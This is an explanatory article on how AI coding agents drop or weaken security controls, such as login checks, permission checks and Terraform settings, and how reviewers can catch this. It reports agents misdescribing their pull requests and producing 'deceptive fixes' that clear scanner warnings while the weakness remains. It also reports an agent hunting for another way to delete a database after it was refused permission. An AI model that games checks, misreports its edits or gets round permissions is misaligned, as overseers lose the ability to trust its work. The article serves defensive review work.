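AWS's peer review rule requires a second person to review an engineer's access to the live system, in line with NIST's separation of duties. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that access on this scale should require peer review whether or not AI is involved.

However, a second person can miss the same problems as the first. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems the computer hadn't flagged and to follow its bad recommendations. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow bad recommendations but no less likely to miss unflagged problems, the more worrying error for silent removals.

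A second reviewer who reads the same summary as the first may therefore add little. The second review is more useful if the reviewer has different knowledge, which usually means asking the control owner. The owner of Cost Explorer could have said whether the service could be offline during a rebuild, and the owner of the data at Meta could have said which engineers were supposed to see it. It also helps if the second reviewer reads the diff and notes what the change will affect before reading the agent's explanation, then compares the two.

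Brandwine doubts that people can do such reviews at high speed. He told Lyons that companies should use human approval "judiciously, where you absolutely need it". Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in this view, because customers can run many more agents if nobody has to approve each action. The advice is still sound, and it fits the AWS rule, which requires peer review only for production access.

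A mandatory review also needs reviewers who have time to do it. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and several of its engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in outages. One anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". If that is common, adding a required approval will not necessarily make reviewers read the code.

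### When "user error" excuses badly designed permissions

Critics of professional responsibility reasonably reply that people make mistakes, so a well-designed system limits the damage one mistake can do. If an agent inherits an engineer's full permissions and one bad decision can delete a live service, the design is at fault. Calling the result "user error" blames whoever was at the keyboard and excuses the people who set the permissions. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports a similar warning from IBM that keeping a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

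The reply is largely right about the Cost Explorer outage, and Amazon's own account supports it. A role that gives an engineer more access than anyone intended is a defect in the permissions. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review, also changed the system rather than just telling engineers to be more careful. In its March correction, Amazon went further and said its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". Even when an engineer makes a mistake, the company may have made it too easy to make, so "user error" is at best half of the explanation.

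But the reply only moves responsibility for the judgement to another professional. Someone configured that role, and someone decided the agent should run with its operator's permissions. Those decisions depend on the same knowledge of who needs access and what the business can tolerate. If an agent had proposed the role, its owner would have had just as much reason to check it.

Tighter permissions for the agent would also have helped less at Meta. They could have kept it from posting on the forum, but the harmful change used an employee's access. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access, only a human who trusted its output. Restricting the employee might have helped, for example by requiring the data's owner to approve any change to who could see it. Engadget adds that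 Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues behind the breach, so the employee probably wasn't the only weak point.

Permissions are most useful for blocking actions that an agent should never take. According to The Next Web, Amazon combines fixed bans on destructive actions with a maximum set of privileges for each agent and a narrower set for each task. The company has to enforce these limits outside the agent. Brandwine describes agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, fixated on deleting and recreating it, and looked for another way to do so when told they lacked permission. He says it worked much better to explain that the deletion would disrupt production, but an agent can still ignore an explanation in a prompt.

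Permissions aren't enough when the same action is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. An agent that maintains access rules needs permission to edit them, and the same permission lets it open a restricted table to the whole company. The table's owner has to decide which edits are acceptable.

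## Security checks that disappeared while code was being revised

Contrast Security's *Too Many Cooks* describes a test in which AI agents did all the writing, reviewing and revising of some code. They added a login check in one round and removed it in the next. Nobody asked the check's owner about the removal, and a control's owner can object to an edit only if someone asks.

### A login check that lasted one round

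Contrast gave one agent a specification, a written description of what a program should do, and had it write the code. Six other agents then reviewed the code. Most of them focused on a technical subject, such as security flaws, access control or architecture, but the product-fit reviewer had instructions to flag anything that went beyond the specification. The writing agent received all the comments together and revised the code, and the cycle repeated for a set number of rounds.

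The agent's task was to build an endpoint, an address where a program accepts requests, for deleting database records. The first draft deleted records, but it had no login check and didn't check whether the caller was an administrator. The reviewers pointed this out immediately. In the second draft, the agent added both checks, a field recording which users were administrators, and a transaction to ensure that a deletion would either finish completely or change nothing.

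The added login checks satisfied five of the six reviewers. The product-fit reviewer objected that the specification didn't call for a login and rated the addition a high-severity problem. In its final revision, the writing agent removed the checks, so anyone on the network could delete records.

The writing agent had received the comments as a flat list, with no indication that security comments outranked product comments. Contrast argues that such a list favours deletion, because security reviewers usually ask for more code and product reviewers for less. When two comments conflict, deleting the disputed code is often the easiest way to resolve the most comments.

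The order of the rounds probably made this worse. Once the login check was in place, the reviewers who wanted it had no reason to mention it, so the main comment about it was the objection. Contrast notes that pipelines like this one keep no memory of earlier rounds. The check was therefore easiest to remove just after those reviewers were satisfied. The pipeline also ended with a revision rather than a review, so no reviewer saw the final version.

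Contrast calls this a failure of system design rather than of the model, since every agent followed its instructions. That seems a little generous to the model, because a competent developer told that a login was out of scope would ask before opening a delete function to the whole network.

Most of Contrast's remedies are sensible design changes. A team can rank security comments above others, forbid the writing agent to remove a control in response to a non-security comment, or run a separate check for deleted controls. If the reviewers still disagree after two or three rounds, a person should decide. That person would answer a question such as whether an endpoint should require an administrator's login, which is much easier than reviewing a diff.

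This is one case, reported by Contrast, which sells security software. Contrast doesn't say how many other runs kept their login checks, so the case doesn't show how often the checks disappear.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) took 24 small programs with working defences and had language models revise each one ten times, with requests such as adding features or improving speed. With GPT-5-Nano and no safeguards, 12.5% of runs ended with more hidden security weaknesses than they began with. A weakness counted as hidden if a scanner, which checks code against a fixed list of security rules without running it, had no rule for it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, counted the hidden weaknesses.

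The researchers then rejected every revision that gave the scanner something new to report. The scanner's results stayed clean, but the share of runs with added hidden weaknesses rose to 20.8%. They suggest that clean scans led the model to make bolder rewrites, but the rise seems to amount to about eight runs out of 96, so it could also be chance. Rejecting revisions that failed the ordinary tests didn't help either (22.9%). The share fell to 2.1% only with a system that also listed the program's security controls and rejected any revision that removed an important one. GPT-5-Nano is small and now old, and the programs were single files of at most 392 lines, so the percentages may not carry over to current agents. The scanner's blind spot doesn't depend on the model, though, and it also affects repairs to infrastructure.

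### Reviewing the specification before any code exists

The product-fit reviewer was right that the specification didn't require a login. In a separate test, Contrast had a panel of four agents review six specifications before anyone had written code. The panel covered trust, access control, architecture and data handling. Four of the specifications had deliberate design flaws, and two were supposed to be secure.

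The panel flagged all four flawed specifications. It also found problems in the two "secure" ones, and Contrast agreed. One of the two described an ordinary login system based on signed tokens, which a program checks to confirm who is making a request. The specification named the signing method but didn't require the checking code to accept only that method. This is the usual setup for a known attack, in which a forged token names a different method and the checking code accepts it.

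The test used only six specifications, and Contrast wrote the flaws itself. The panel found something in every specification, so the test doesn't show whether it would ever pass a sound one. If it always objects, people will learn to ignore it, making it less useful than these results suggest.

Contrast recommends that a team with the budget for only one review should review the specification. That may be good advice for a new endpoint. If the specification had included one line requiring an administrator's login, the product-fit reviewer would have had no grounds to object. But most changes are to existing code, where an agent can break a control even when the specification is perfect.

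### One changed word in a block of moved code

In 2025 the coding service sketch.dev had an outage after a language model moved some code from one file to another. Schneier (2025) explains in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* that the model changed one word during the move, replacing `break` with `continue`. In a loop, `break` makes a program stop repeating and `continue` makes it start the next repetition. The change turned code that should have logged an error and moved on into an infinite loop, which crashed the system.

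The developers had reviewed the change and missed the word. In their account, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle*, they call it a small edit within a larger move. They also blame Git, the program most developers use to track versions of code. Git can recognise a whole file that someone has moved and edited, but they say it can't do the same for a block of code within a file.

People usually move code by cutting and pasting, so it arrives unchanged. A language model may instead retype the whole block, and it can change any line in the process. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the developers' fix was to let the agent copy and paste too. Schneier thinks specific patches can prevent this failure but that the larger problem is much harder to solve.

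The outage didn't involve a security control, but the same slip could weaken one. Suppose an agent moves a function for deleting records from one file to another, and the diff looks like this:

```
records.py
- def delete_record(user, record_id):
-     if not user.is_admin:
-         raise PermissionError
-     log_deletion(user, record_id)
-     db.delete(record_id)

admin.py
+ def delete_record(user, record_id):
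+     if not user.is_active:
+         raise PermissionError
+     log_deletion(user, record_id)
+     db.delete(record_id)
```

Any active user can now delete records, because the agent changed `is_admin` to `is_active` when it moved the function. Git compares each file with its own earlier version, so it reports five deleted lines in one file and five new lines in the other. The reviewer has to compare the two blocks by eye, and in a real change they may be hundreds of lines long and many files apart. If the agent had made the same edit without moving the function, the diff would have shown one deleted line and one added line, making the changed word easy to spot.

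Git has had a partial remedy since 2017. Its `--color-moved` option gives lines that have only moved their own colours, while edited lines stay in the usual red and green. In the example above, only the two lines with `is_admin` and `is_active` would stay red and green. In *diff.c*, Beller (2017) illustrated the option with a "potentially malicious" change that moves the check for an authorised user from before a sensitive operation to after it. A reviewer who searches for the check will still find it, because no line's wording changes, but Git reveals the swap by switching colours where the order of the lines has changed.

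Git's option for colouring moved code is off by default. The Git manual, quoted in Folkesson's *TIL*, sets a minimum of 20 letters and digits for a moved block, so Git may not mark a very short check. Indentation often changes when code moves, and Git then recognises the move only if the reviewer also sets Git to ignore spaces. For long diffs, Schöler's *Git diff* recommends `dimmed-zebra` mode, which greys out code that moved unchanged. Many people review code on a website, where this colouring may be missing. GitLab users asked for it in *Investigate "zebra" diff highlighting*. Reviewers who don't have it can download the change and run the diff locally.

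It's simpler still for the reviewer to ask the agent to submit the moved code first, with no edits, and then the edits as a second change. A tool can confirm that the moved text is identical, so the person only has to read the second change. This would also discourage needless moves. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) found that agents' bug fixes frequently include refactoring (reorganising code without intending to change what it does) that is unnecessary or unsafe. It also cites earlier research in which reviewers had to work harder when a change mixed refactoring with new behaviour.

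Reviewers can't rely on an agent's description of a refactoring to tell them what else changed. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by agents and found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of them, and in 3.5% of those for refactoring. They sorted the mismatches by hand and found that the most common fault in refactoring requests was a description that left out significant changes (40.5%). In other kinds of request, such as bug fixes, agents more often claimed changes that they hadn't made.

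The low overall rate is reassuring about descriptions in general, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions mostly fit their edits, but neither study could easily have detected a silent removal. Gong and colleagues scored each description on its length, the types of file it mentioned and the type of task. A description that accurately covered forty changed lines but omitted one removed check would still score well.

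### Five ways a control can disappear from application code

These cases suggest a classification by what happens to the control, since that determines how a reviewer can find out.

| What happens to the control | Example | How to detect it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Asked to simplify some code, a model removes the function that validates users' input | Read the deleted lines before the added ones, and check a list of named controls against the new code | Nobody put the control on the list |
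| Bypassed | Asked for an administrator shortcut, a model adds a path that skips the permission check | Compare lists of routes and their required permissions from before and after | The new way in isn't a route, for example a scheduled job |
| Rewritten more weakly | `is_admin` becomes `is_active` | Run a negative test with an ordinary user's account | The test only tries someone with no account |
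| Moved so that it no longer runs, or runs too late | The permission check comes after the deletion | Use a move-aware diff, and a negative test that inspects the data afterwards | The test only reads the error message |
| Lost because nobody wrote the requirement down | A rewrite follows a specification that never mentions a login | Review the specification, compare similar routes and ask the control owner | The similar routes lack the check too |

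The examples of deletion and bypassing come from Chen, Bian and colleagues, and neither triggered a scanner alert. In the deletion, the scanner found no flaw because the program still built its database queries safely, but a layer of defence was gone. In a third case, a request to improve performance led the model to replace specific error handling with a block that silently discarded errors. The program kept running, but anyone investigating an attack later would have had less information.

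A control can fall into more than one row. The writing agent in Contrast's test deleted the login check because nobody had written the requirement down. Reading the deleted lines would have revealed the removal, but only a written requirement would have kept the argument from starting again in the next round.

A route is an address in a web application together with the kind of request it accepts, such as a request to delete a record. A tool can list every route and the permission it requires in both the old code and the new, then compare the two lists. For Contrast's endpoint, the entry would have changed from "administrator" to "none" between the second draft and the third, which a reviewer would spot much more easily than the missing lines of code. The comparison also catches new routes that require no permission. The lists should come from a program rather than from the agent's own summary.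 The comparison will still miss a weakened check if the permission keeps its old name, and it may miss checks written inside the function that handles the request.

Carefully written negative tests cover more of the table than any other method. A good one for the delete endpoint would send the same request without a login, then as an ordinary user, then as an administrator. The program should refuse the first two, and the record should still exist after each refusal. In Beller's example, an unauthorised caller gets an error message, but only after the sensitive operation has run, so a test that checked only for the error would pass. The test should also require the administrator's request to succeed, because otherwise a broken endpoint would pass.

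An agent that removes a login check will cause the negative test for that check to fail, and may then edit the test as if it were out of date. It's safest to keep these tests where the agent can't change them. If that isn't practical, a reviewer should treat an edit to a negative test as an edit to the control itself.

A person or a program has to write the list of named controls. Chen, Bian and colleagues used a program that looked for functions whose names suggested a security control, such as those beginning with "validate", "sanitize" or "auth". To find controls with unusual names, the program also traced backwards from each sensitive operation, looking for functions between that operation and a user's input. Such a list works well against deletion but less well against weakening, because a check that looks only for a function's name will miss a function whose contents an agent has emptied.

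### Would another AI reviewer notice?

In Contrast's test, AI reviewers noticed the missing login at once. Whether they would do so in general depends a good deal on whether the loss is visible in the diff. (Unlike Claude Code's classifier, these reviewers read finished code.)

In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 89 pull requests with a known security flaw and 50 without one. They made 37 of the flawed ones by reversing real security fixes, so each diff shows a protection being removed. Their AI reviewer, PRGuard, named the right flaw in all 37 with each of two models. Models have improved at this since 2025, when *AbsenceBench* found that they struggled to identify which lines were missing from a document, even when given the original. However, the reversed fixes were small and localised, whereas an agent's deletion may be buried in a much larger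 change.

PRGuard also didn't always block a change when it noticed a flaw. It blocked 26 of those 37 pull requests when running on GPT-5.5 and 33 when running on DeepSeek v4-pro. In the others it reported the flaw without blocking the change, so someone still had to read the review and act on it. A team that merges whatever the AI reviewer doesn't block would have merged those pull requests.

The results were worse when a change left out a check it should have included. PRGuard named the flaw in three of seven such cases built from real fixes. In a separate set of 14 cases with missing checks, the researchers compared it with CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer. Each blocked nine. PRGuard, running on DeepSeek, named the right flaw in nine cases and CodeRabbit in three. CodeRabbit therefore blocked at least six changes for some other reason, and a developer who fixed only what it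 reported in those cases would have left the real flaw unfixed.

PRGuard's advantage comes partly from searching unchanged code for similar routes that have a check the new one lacks. CodeRabbit found none of the seven flaws for which the evidence lay outside the edited files. The setup favored PRGuard, since its makers ran the comparison and some of the cases were flaws that PRGuard had discovered. PRGuard's false alarm rate was tolerable, as it blocked four or five of the 50 pull requests without the flaw, depending on the model.

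Flaws that people introduced by accident are a harder and more realistic test than reversed fixes. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, an October study, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced 265 known flaws in nine major projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, to the changes that had introduced them or, in seven cases, had failed to fix them. They gave eight AI models each change, its original description and the rest of the project's code. The models had no hint about the flaw and no access to the web or the project's later history. A model scored only if it explained the cause of the flaw, so identifying the right line alone earned no credit.

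The eight models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6 found the most, but its lead over GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 was not statistically significant. Models are improving quickly. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol had found. But all eight models missed the same 23 flaws, many more than would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Each additional AI reviewer therefore tends to catch fewer new flaws.

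In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. In a nine-line change to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, a request kept pointing at memory that the program had already released. All eight models reported something in the affected file, and four described a memory leak instead. A person who skims such a report and sees the right file name may think the model caught the flaw.

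On average, the models found about half of the logic errors and nearly three in four of the memory errors. That is discouraging for anyone reviewing security controls, because logic errors are the closest to a missing or misplaced permission check. The models also did worse when the cause of a flaw was spread over several files. Their reports were long enough that the order of the items mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0% of the flaws, but someone who read only the first item in each report would have learned of about half.

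Tools built for security did not always catch more flaws. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws than the same model in its ordinary coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness found 7.7 percentage points more than Claude Opus 5.5 on its own, at about ten times the typical cost.

The study's results may differ for web applications, where most login checks are, because all nine projects are written in C, C++ or Rust. Every change contained a known flaw, and the researchers didn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answers and was also one of the models tested, although a second model agreed with its judgments on 96.9% of the reports.

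All 265 changes had already passed whatever review their projects gave them, so the best models caught about three quarters of what people had let through. This doesn't show whether people or models review better, because the study left out flaws that people caught before merging. But it is a strong argument for adding an AI reviewer, especially since Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that maintainers still merge many flawed security changes made by agents.

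How a team combines AI reviewers matters more than how many it has. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tried several arrangements on 100 real pull requests and compared the comments with those of human reviewers. Two independent reviewers did hardly better than one, and a reviewer paired with a critic did worse than one alone. In one case the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in, so the final report left the bug out. Contrast's login check disappeared in much the same way, when an agent settled a disagreement by giving up the more important point.

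Qiu and Gill then required both agents to cite specific code when they disagreed, and the pair performed best of the arrangements they tried. The same rule would suit a panel like Contrast's. An AI reviewer, like a second human reviewer, should also see the diff before the author's description, because Yang and colleagues cite research in which persuasive descriptions biased AI security reviews.

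### Agents often recognise flaws that they don't report

The agent that wrote the code can also be a useful reviewer if someone asks it to review. In a November study, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task was to fill in missing code where the project had once had a memory flaw. The researchers prepared two versions of every project, identical except that similar code elsewhere was safe in one and unsafe in the other. Across five agents, the share of secure answers was an average of 35.4 percentage points lower in the unsafe version.

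The researchers then went back to three of the agents, GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Whenever one had written the flaw, they asked it in the same conversation, "Review the implementation you just wrote. Does it contain any bugs?" On average, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. General warnings and unrelated bugs didn't count.

Without that question, Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in its final message in only 11.8% of cases, and GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did. When the researchers instead asked the agents why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. This makes comparing similar routes a less reliable way to find missing checks, because code copied from a route with no permission check will match that route.

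The 69.9% applies only to code that did contain the flaw. The researchers didn't ask agents that had written safe code, so it isn't known how often those agents would have reported a flaw that wasn't there. A missing permission check may also be easier or harder to recognise than a memory flaw.

A reviewer should ask the agent about flaws before approving any change near a security control, since asking takes only one message. A narrow question such as "Which checks did you remove, move or loosen, and what now stops an ordinary user from deleting a record?" is probably better than "any bugs?" The agents missed about three in ten flaws even when asked directly, so the reviewer should still run the negative tests if the answer is "none".

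## Terraform repairs that satisfied the scanner but left the weakness

Teams also give agents the narrower job of clearing a scanner's warnings. A scanner compares text with fixed rules, so an edit can satisfy a rule while the weakness remains. Rerunning the scanner is an easy check, but it only confirms that the warning has gone. Researchers call such a repair a deceptive fix. The term doesn't imply intent, since the model may have produced the smallest edit that cleared the warning.

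### Five checks on 288 repairs

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) collected 96 Terraform repairs from each of three models. Of these, 68 were to files from real GitHub projects, and the other 28 were to AWS configurations in which the researchers had planted a single security flaw. For each repair, the model received the whole file and one warning from Checkov, a widely used open-source scanner. The researchers told the model to write a minimal patch for that warning and leave unrelated resources alone, but didn't explain what the rule was for. The model had one attempt.

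The researchers then ran five checks. These are the results for the first model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Check | What a pass means | Repairs that passed, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Target warning | Checkov no longer reports the warning that prompted the repair | 80 (83.3%) |
| Full rescan | Checkov reports no warnings at all | 10 (10.4%) |
| Validation | Terraform accepts the file's structure | 87 (90.6%) |
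| Plan | Terraform can compute a plan from the file | 38 (39.6%) |
| Plan comparison | The researchers could compare the new plan with the original one | 37 (38.5%) |

The percentages fall, rise and fall again because a repair didn't have to pass one check to reach the next. For example, a repair can produce a valid Terraform plan while Checkov still reports a dozen warnings.

Alsaid and colleagues told the models to fix one warning and leave everything else alone, so even a perfect repair would fail the full rescan if the file already had other warnings. The 10.4% therefore partly measures how many problems the files had before the repair, although the researchers treat the drop from 83.3% to 10.4% as central evidence that clearing a warning proves little.

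The 39.6% is also a poor measure of the repairs. Terraform couldn't produce a plan for many of the real-world files even before a model changed them, because it couldn't load all their dependencies in the test environment. Only 14 of the 68 real-world repairs reached the plan comparison, against 23 of the 28 with planted flaws. When the researchers supplied the missing dependencies, the 14 rose to 45. A repair may be fine even if its plan fails, but without a plan the reviewer has no list of what will change, which is a good reason to fix the setup before approving anything.

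### Ten deceptive fixes, out of 14 or out of 45

The plan comparison shows what a repair would change, but someone still has to decide whether the change removes the weakness. People judged the repairs that reached this stage and found no deceptive fixes from any of the three models for the planted flaws. For the real-world files, they judged 14 repairs per model and found 10 deceptive fixes from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (71.4%), 9 from GPT-4o (64.3%) and 8 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57.1%).

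These are shares of 14 repairs, not of 68 or 96. With so few cases, the 71.4% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The 14 also weren't a random sample, since they were the repairs whose files produced a plan without help. Another 31 repairs reached the comparison after the researchers supplied the missing pieces. People found no deceptive fixes among those 31; 28 were good and three left the original warning in place. Across all 45, the first model's rate of deceptive fixes is 22%.

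The lower figure is probably the better guide because it covers more files and is close to a result that Alsaid and colleagues cite from Low, Cheh and Chen (2024), who used GPT-4 to clear Checkov warnings. In that study, 20.4% of the apparent successes either failed validation or didn't address the actual problem. Even that rate is far too high for a team to merge every repair that clears the warning.

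Some of the paper's smaller figures are inconsistent. Its percentages imply that 41 of GPT-4o's repairs and 45 of Claude's reached the plan comparison, but it reports judgements on only 37 for each model. It also reports that 80.0% of GPT-4o's nine deceptive fixes introduced a new warning, which would be 7.2 repairs. The comparison between models is therefore less certain than the results for the first model.

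All three models were old when the study appeared in June 2026. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model from 2025. Current agents may do much better, especially if they can try a repair several times.

There is some evidence that newer models still write configurations that trigger many scanner warnings. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) had 12 model set-ups, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, write infrastructure files from scratch. Three scanners reported 3.2 to 3.9 times as many problems per resource as in human-written files of similar size. About half of the prompts asked for something insecure, such as an open port, but every set-up still did worse than people when Shaw left those prompts out. This result is about writing files, not repairing them, and a scanner warning isn't always a real weakness.

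### What does CKV2_AWS_11 check?

Nine of the first model's ten deceptive fixes responded to one Checkov rule, CKV2_AWS_11. Alsaid and colleagues say this rule detects access policies with a wildcard (`*`) in the resource field, which lets the holder act on every resource in the account. They report that the model rearranged each policy so that Checkov no longer detected the wildcard, but the permission stayed as broad as before.

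That would be a serious failure, but the rule's documentation doesn't match that description. In Checkov's list of rules, CKV2_AWS_11 checks that private networks in AWS have flow logging, which records the traffic going in and out. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* describes the matching rule in its own product the same way and rates it low severity. Alsaid and colleagues rate most of the nine repairs as critical.

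Checkov has rules about wildcard permissions under other numbers, so the researchers may have recorded the wrong rule number for a real finding. They may also have judged the repairs against a purpose the rule never had. Until someone re-examines the nine repairs, they are weak evidence about how often deceptive fixes happen or how much harm they do.

A reviewer can easily make the same mistake. An agent's summary might read "Resolved CKV2_AWS_11", and few people remember what that number refers to. Unless the reviewer takes a minute to look it up, they can't tell whether the edit has anything to do with the problem.

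The rule as documented can also produce a deceptive fix. Suppose Checkov reports that a company's private network has no flow log, and an agent adds this:

```
resource "aws_flow_log" "main" {
  vpc_id          = aws_vpc.main.id
  traffic_type    = "ACCEPT"
  log_destination = aws_cloudwatch_log_group.flow.arn
  iam_role_arn    = aws_iam_role.flow.arn
}
```

The network now has a flow log, so the warning should disappear. The only argument Palo Alto Networks tells people to set is `vpc_id`, which connects the log to the network. But `traffic_type` is set to `"ACCEPT"`, so the log records only connections the firewall allowed. Palo Alto Networks recommends recording the rejected ones, because they help reveal unusual traffic. Someone trying one blocked port after another would leave no trace in this log. Reviewers will look at `traffic_type` if they ask what the log is for, rather than only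 whether the warning has gone.

### A repair that changed the wrong setting

Sometimes the scanner notices a failure that a person might approve. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, gives an example with a launch configuration, a template that AWS uses to start servers. The template gave each server a public internet address and left its disk unencrypted. Checkov's warning was about the disk. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked for a repair, made this change:

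```
- associate_public_ip_address = true
+ associate_public_ip_address = false
```

Taking a server off the public internet looks like a security improvement, and it may be one. It would be natural to approve a one-line diff like this under the title "Fix security warning". But the disk is still unencrypted, and if visitors need to reach the server directly, the change could also take a service offline. The diff doesn't reveal the missing encryption, because the encryption setting wasn't there before and isn't there now. The correct repair adds it:

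```
+ root_block_device {
+   encrypted = true
+ }
```

Chauhan caught the mistake by running Checkov again, which showed that the disk rule, CKV_AWS_8, was still failing (this time the paper's description of the rule agrees with Checkov's). Given that result, the model encrypted the disk on its second attempt. This was an ordinary failed repair rather than a deceptive fix, because the warning remained after the first attempt. A second scan takes almost no effort and would catch every repair of this kind, so a person shouldn't have to look for them.

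### How much does feedback help?

Chauhan tested this on 70 faulty files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many servers. Three models repaired each file in three different ways, giving 630 runs. A repair counted as a verified fix if the file could still be read, the rule that prompted the repair no longer failed anywhere in the file, and no previously passing rule failed.

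The models produced verified fixes for the Terraform files 32–50% of the time in one attempt. When they had up to two more attempts and received the scanner's results after each failure, the rate rose to 68–92%.

| Model | One attempt, general instruction | One attempt, failed rule named | Up to three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
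| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

The Kubernetes files were much easier to repair. Both Claude models repaired all 20 in every condition, and Llama 4 Maverick repaired 45% with a general instruction and 100% with feedback.

Most of the benefit of feedback came on the second attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 17 Terraform files on its first attempt, 28 more on its second and one on its third. Over all 70 files, Llama 4 Maverick with feedback produced more verified fixes than Claude Opus 4.6 without it, at about a twelfth of the cost per fix. Teams should probably automate the second scan before paying for a better model.

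Surprisingly, the models did worse on Terraform when the prompt named the failed rule and the affected resource. Chauhan suggests two reasons. That prompt also required the answer in a structured data format, which may have introduced errors, and it may have led the models to repair the named resource but miss others with the same fault. Many of the test files contain several faulty resources, and a repair counted only if the rule passed for all of them, so a model could fix the named resource and still fail.

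This makes the single-attempt rates understate how good the repairs were. The general instruction also didn't say which rule had failed, so the model had to work out which weakness to fix. Some of the gain from feedback must come from giving the model a clear description of the test.

A bigger limitation is that the study used Checkov both to give the model feedback and to verify the final fixes. A fix counted as verified if Checkov accepted it, and nobody checked whether the weakness was gone. Each extra attempt gives the model another chance to either repair the weakness or merely satisfy the rule. Chauhan names human evaluation as a priority for future work. Until someone does it, the 92% is best read as an upper limit on how often the repairs worked.

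A team that feeds scanner results back to an agent should keep at least one check out of that loop. This could be a negative test that the agent can't see or a second scanner with different rules.

### Comparing failed rules before and after

Chauhan's third condition, that no new rule may fail, is useful well beyond this experiment. It avoids the main problem with a full rescan, which fails a good repair because of old warnings elsewhere in the file. The reviewer runs Checkov on the file before the change and again after it, and lists the IDs of the rules that fail each time. Calling these lists *B* (before) and *A* (after), a repair passes if:

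- the rule that prompted the repair isn't in *A*, and
- every rule in *A* was already in *B*.

If a change isn't meant to repair anything, only the second condition applies. A program can do the comparison in seconds.

The comparison might have caught most of the deceptive fixes in the study by Alsaid and colleagues. They write that each one passed every automated check, but their results show that nine of the first model's ten introduced a new Checkov warning, so those nine could not have been clean on a full rescan. New warnings also appeared in 16 of that model's 54 good repairs. A good repair can trigger them by adding a resource, such as a storage bucket for logs, that has its own rules. A new warning is a reason to read the change closely, but automatically rejecting every repair that introduces one would discard many good repairs.

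Chauhan's version can miss failures because it compares rule IDs for the whole file without checking which resource failed. Suppose a file describes a test database without encryption and a customer database with encryption but no logging. An agent receives the logging warning and rewrites the customer database's block to add logging, but drops the encryption line.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
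| Failed rules | Logging, encryption | Encryption |
| Failed rules with the resource | Logging on the customer database; encryption on the test database | Encryption on the test database; encryption on the customer database |

This change removed encryption from the customer database, but a check that compares only rule IDs would count it as a verified fix. The logging warning is gone, and no new rule ID appears because the encryption rule was already failing on the test database. Files with many old warnings are the most exposed, since any rule that already fails can fail again elsewhere without being noticed.

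Comparing pairs of rule and resource, as in the second row, fixes this. Checkov reports the resource along with the rule, so the comparison takes little extra work. If an agent renames a resource, its old warnings will look new, but checking them takes the reviewer only a moment. Some scanners can store a list of known warnings and hide them in later runs. A team that uses this feature should check that it distinguishes between copies of the same resource, such as one in a test folder and one in a production folder.

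Comparing which rules fail on which resources before and after a change still misses a weakness that gets worse within a single resource. For example, an access policy may already fail a rule because it allows every action on a test bucket. If an agent adds a line allowing every action on the customers' bucket, the same rule fails on the same policy, so the comparison shows no new failure.

The list of failed rules can also get shorter without the system getting safer. Deleting a database removes its failures from the scan. Checkov lets people switch off a rule for one resource by adding a comment to the file, which looks like a repair if the reviewer compares only failed rules. A reviewer should check the plan for deletions and the scanner's output for skipped rules.

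Warning totals are even less reliable than lists of warnings. In Shaw's human-written files, scanners reported an average of 4.51 problems per resource in files with one resource and 1.10 in files with twenty or more. An agent could therefore seem to improve security by merging several small files into a large one, without changing any setting.

### Checking the weakness itself

A scanner checks every line equally thoroughly at any hour, which no reviewer does, and a rule that still fails after a repair is good evidence that the repair didn't work. A passing rule is much weaker evidence that it did, because it shows only that the text no longer matches one pattern for one kind of fault. No scanner rule includes the fact that only the payroll team should have access to a particular table, and most don't detect that an application has lost a login check.

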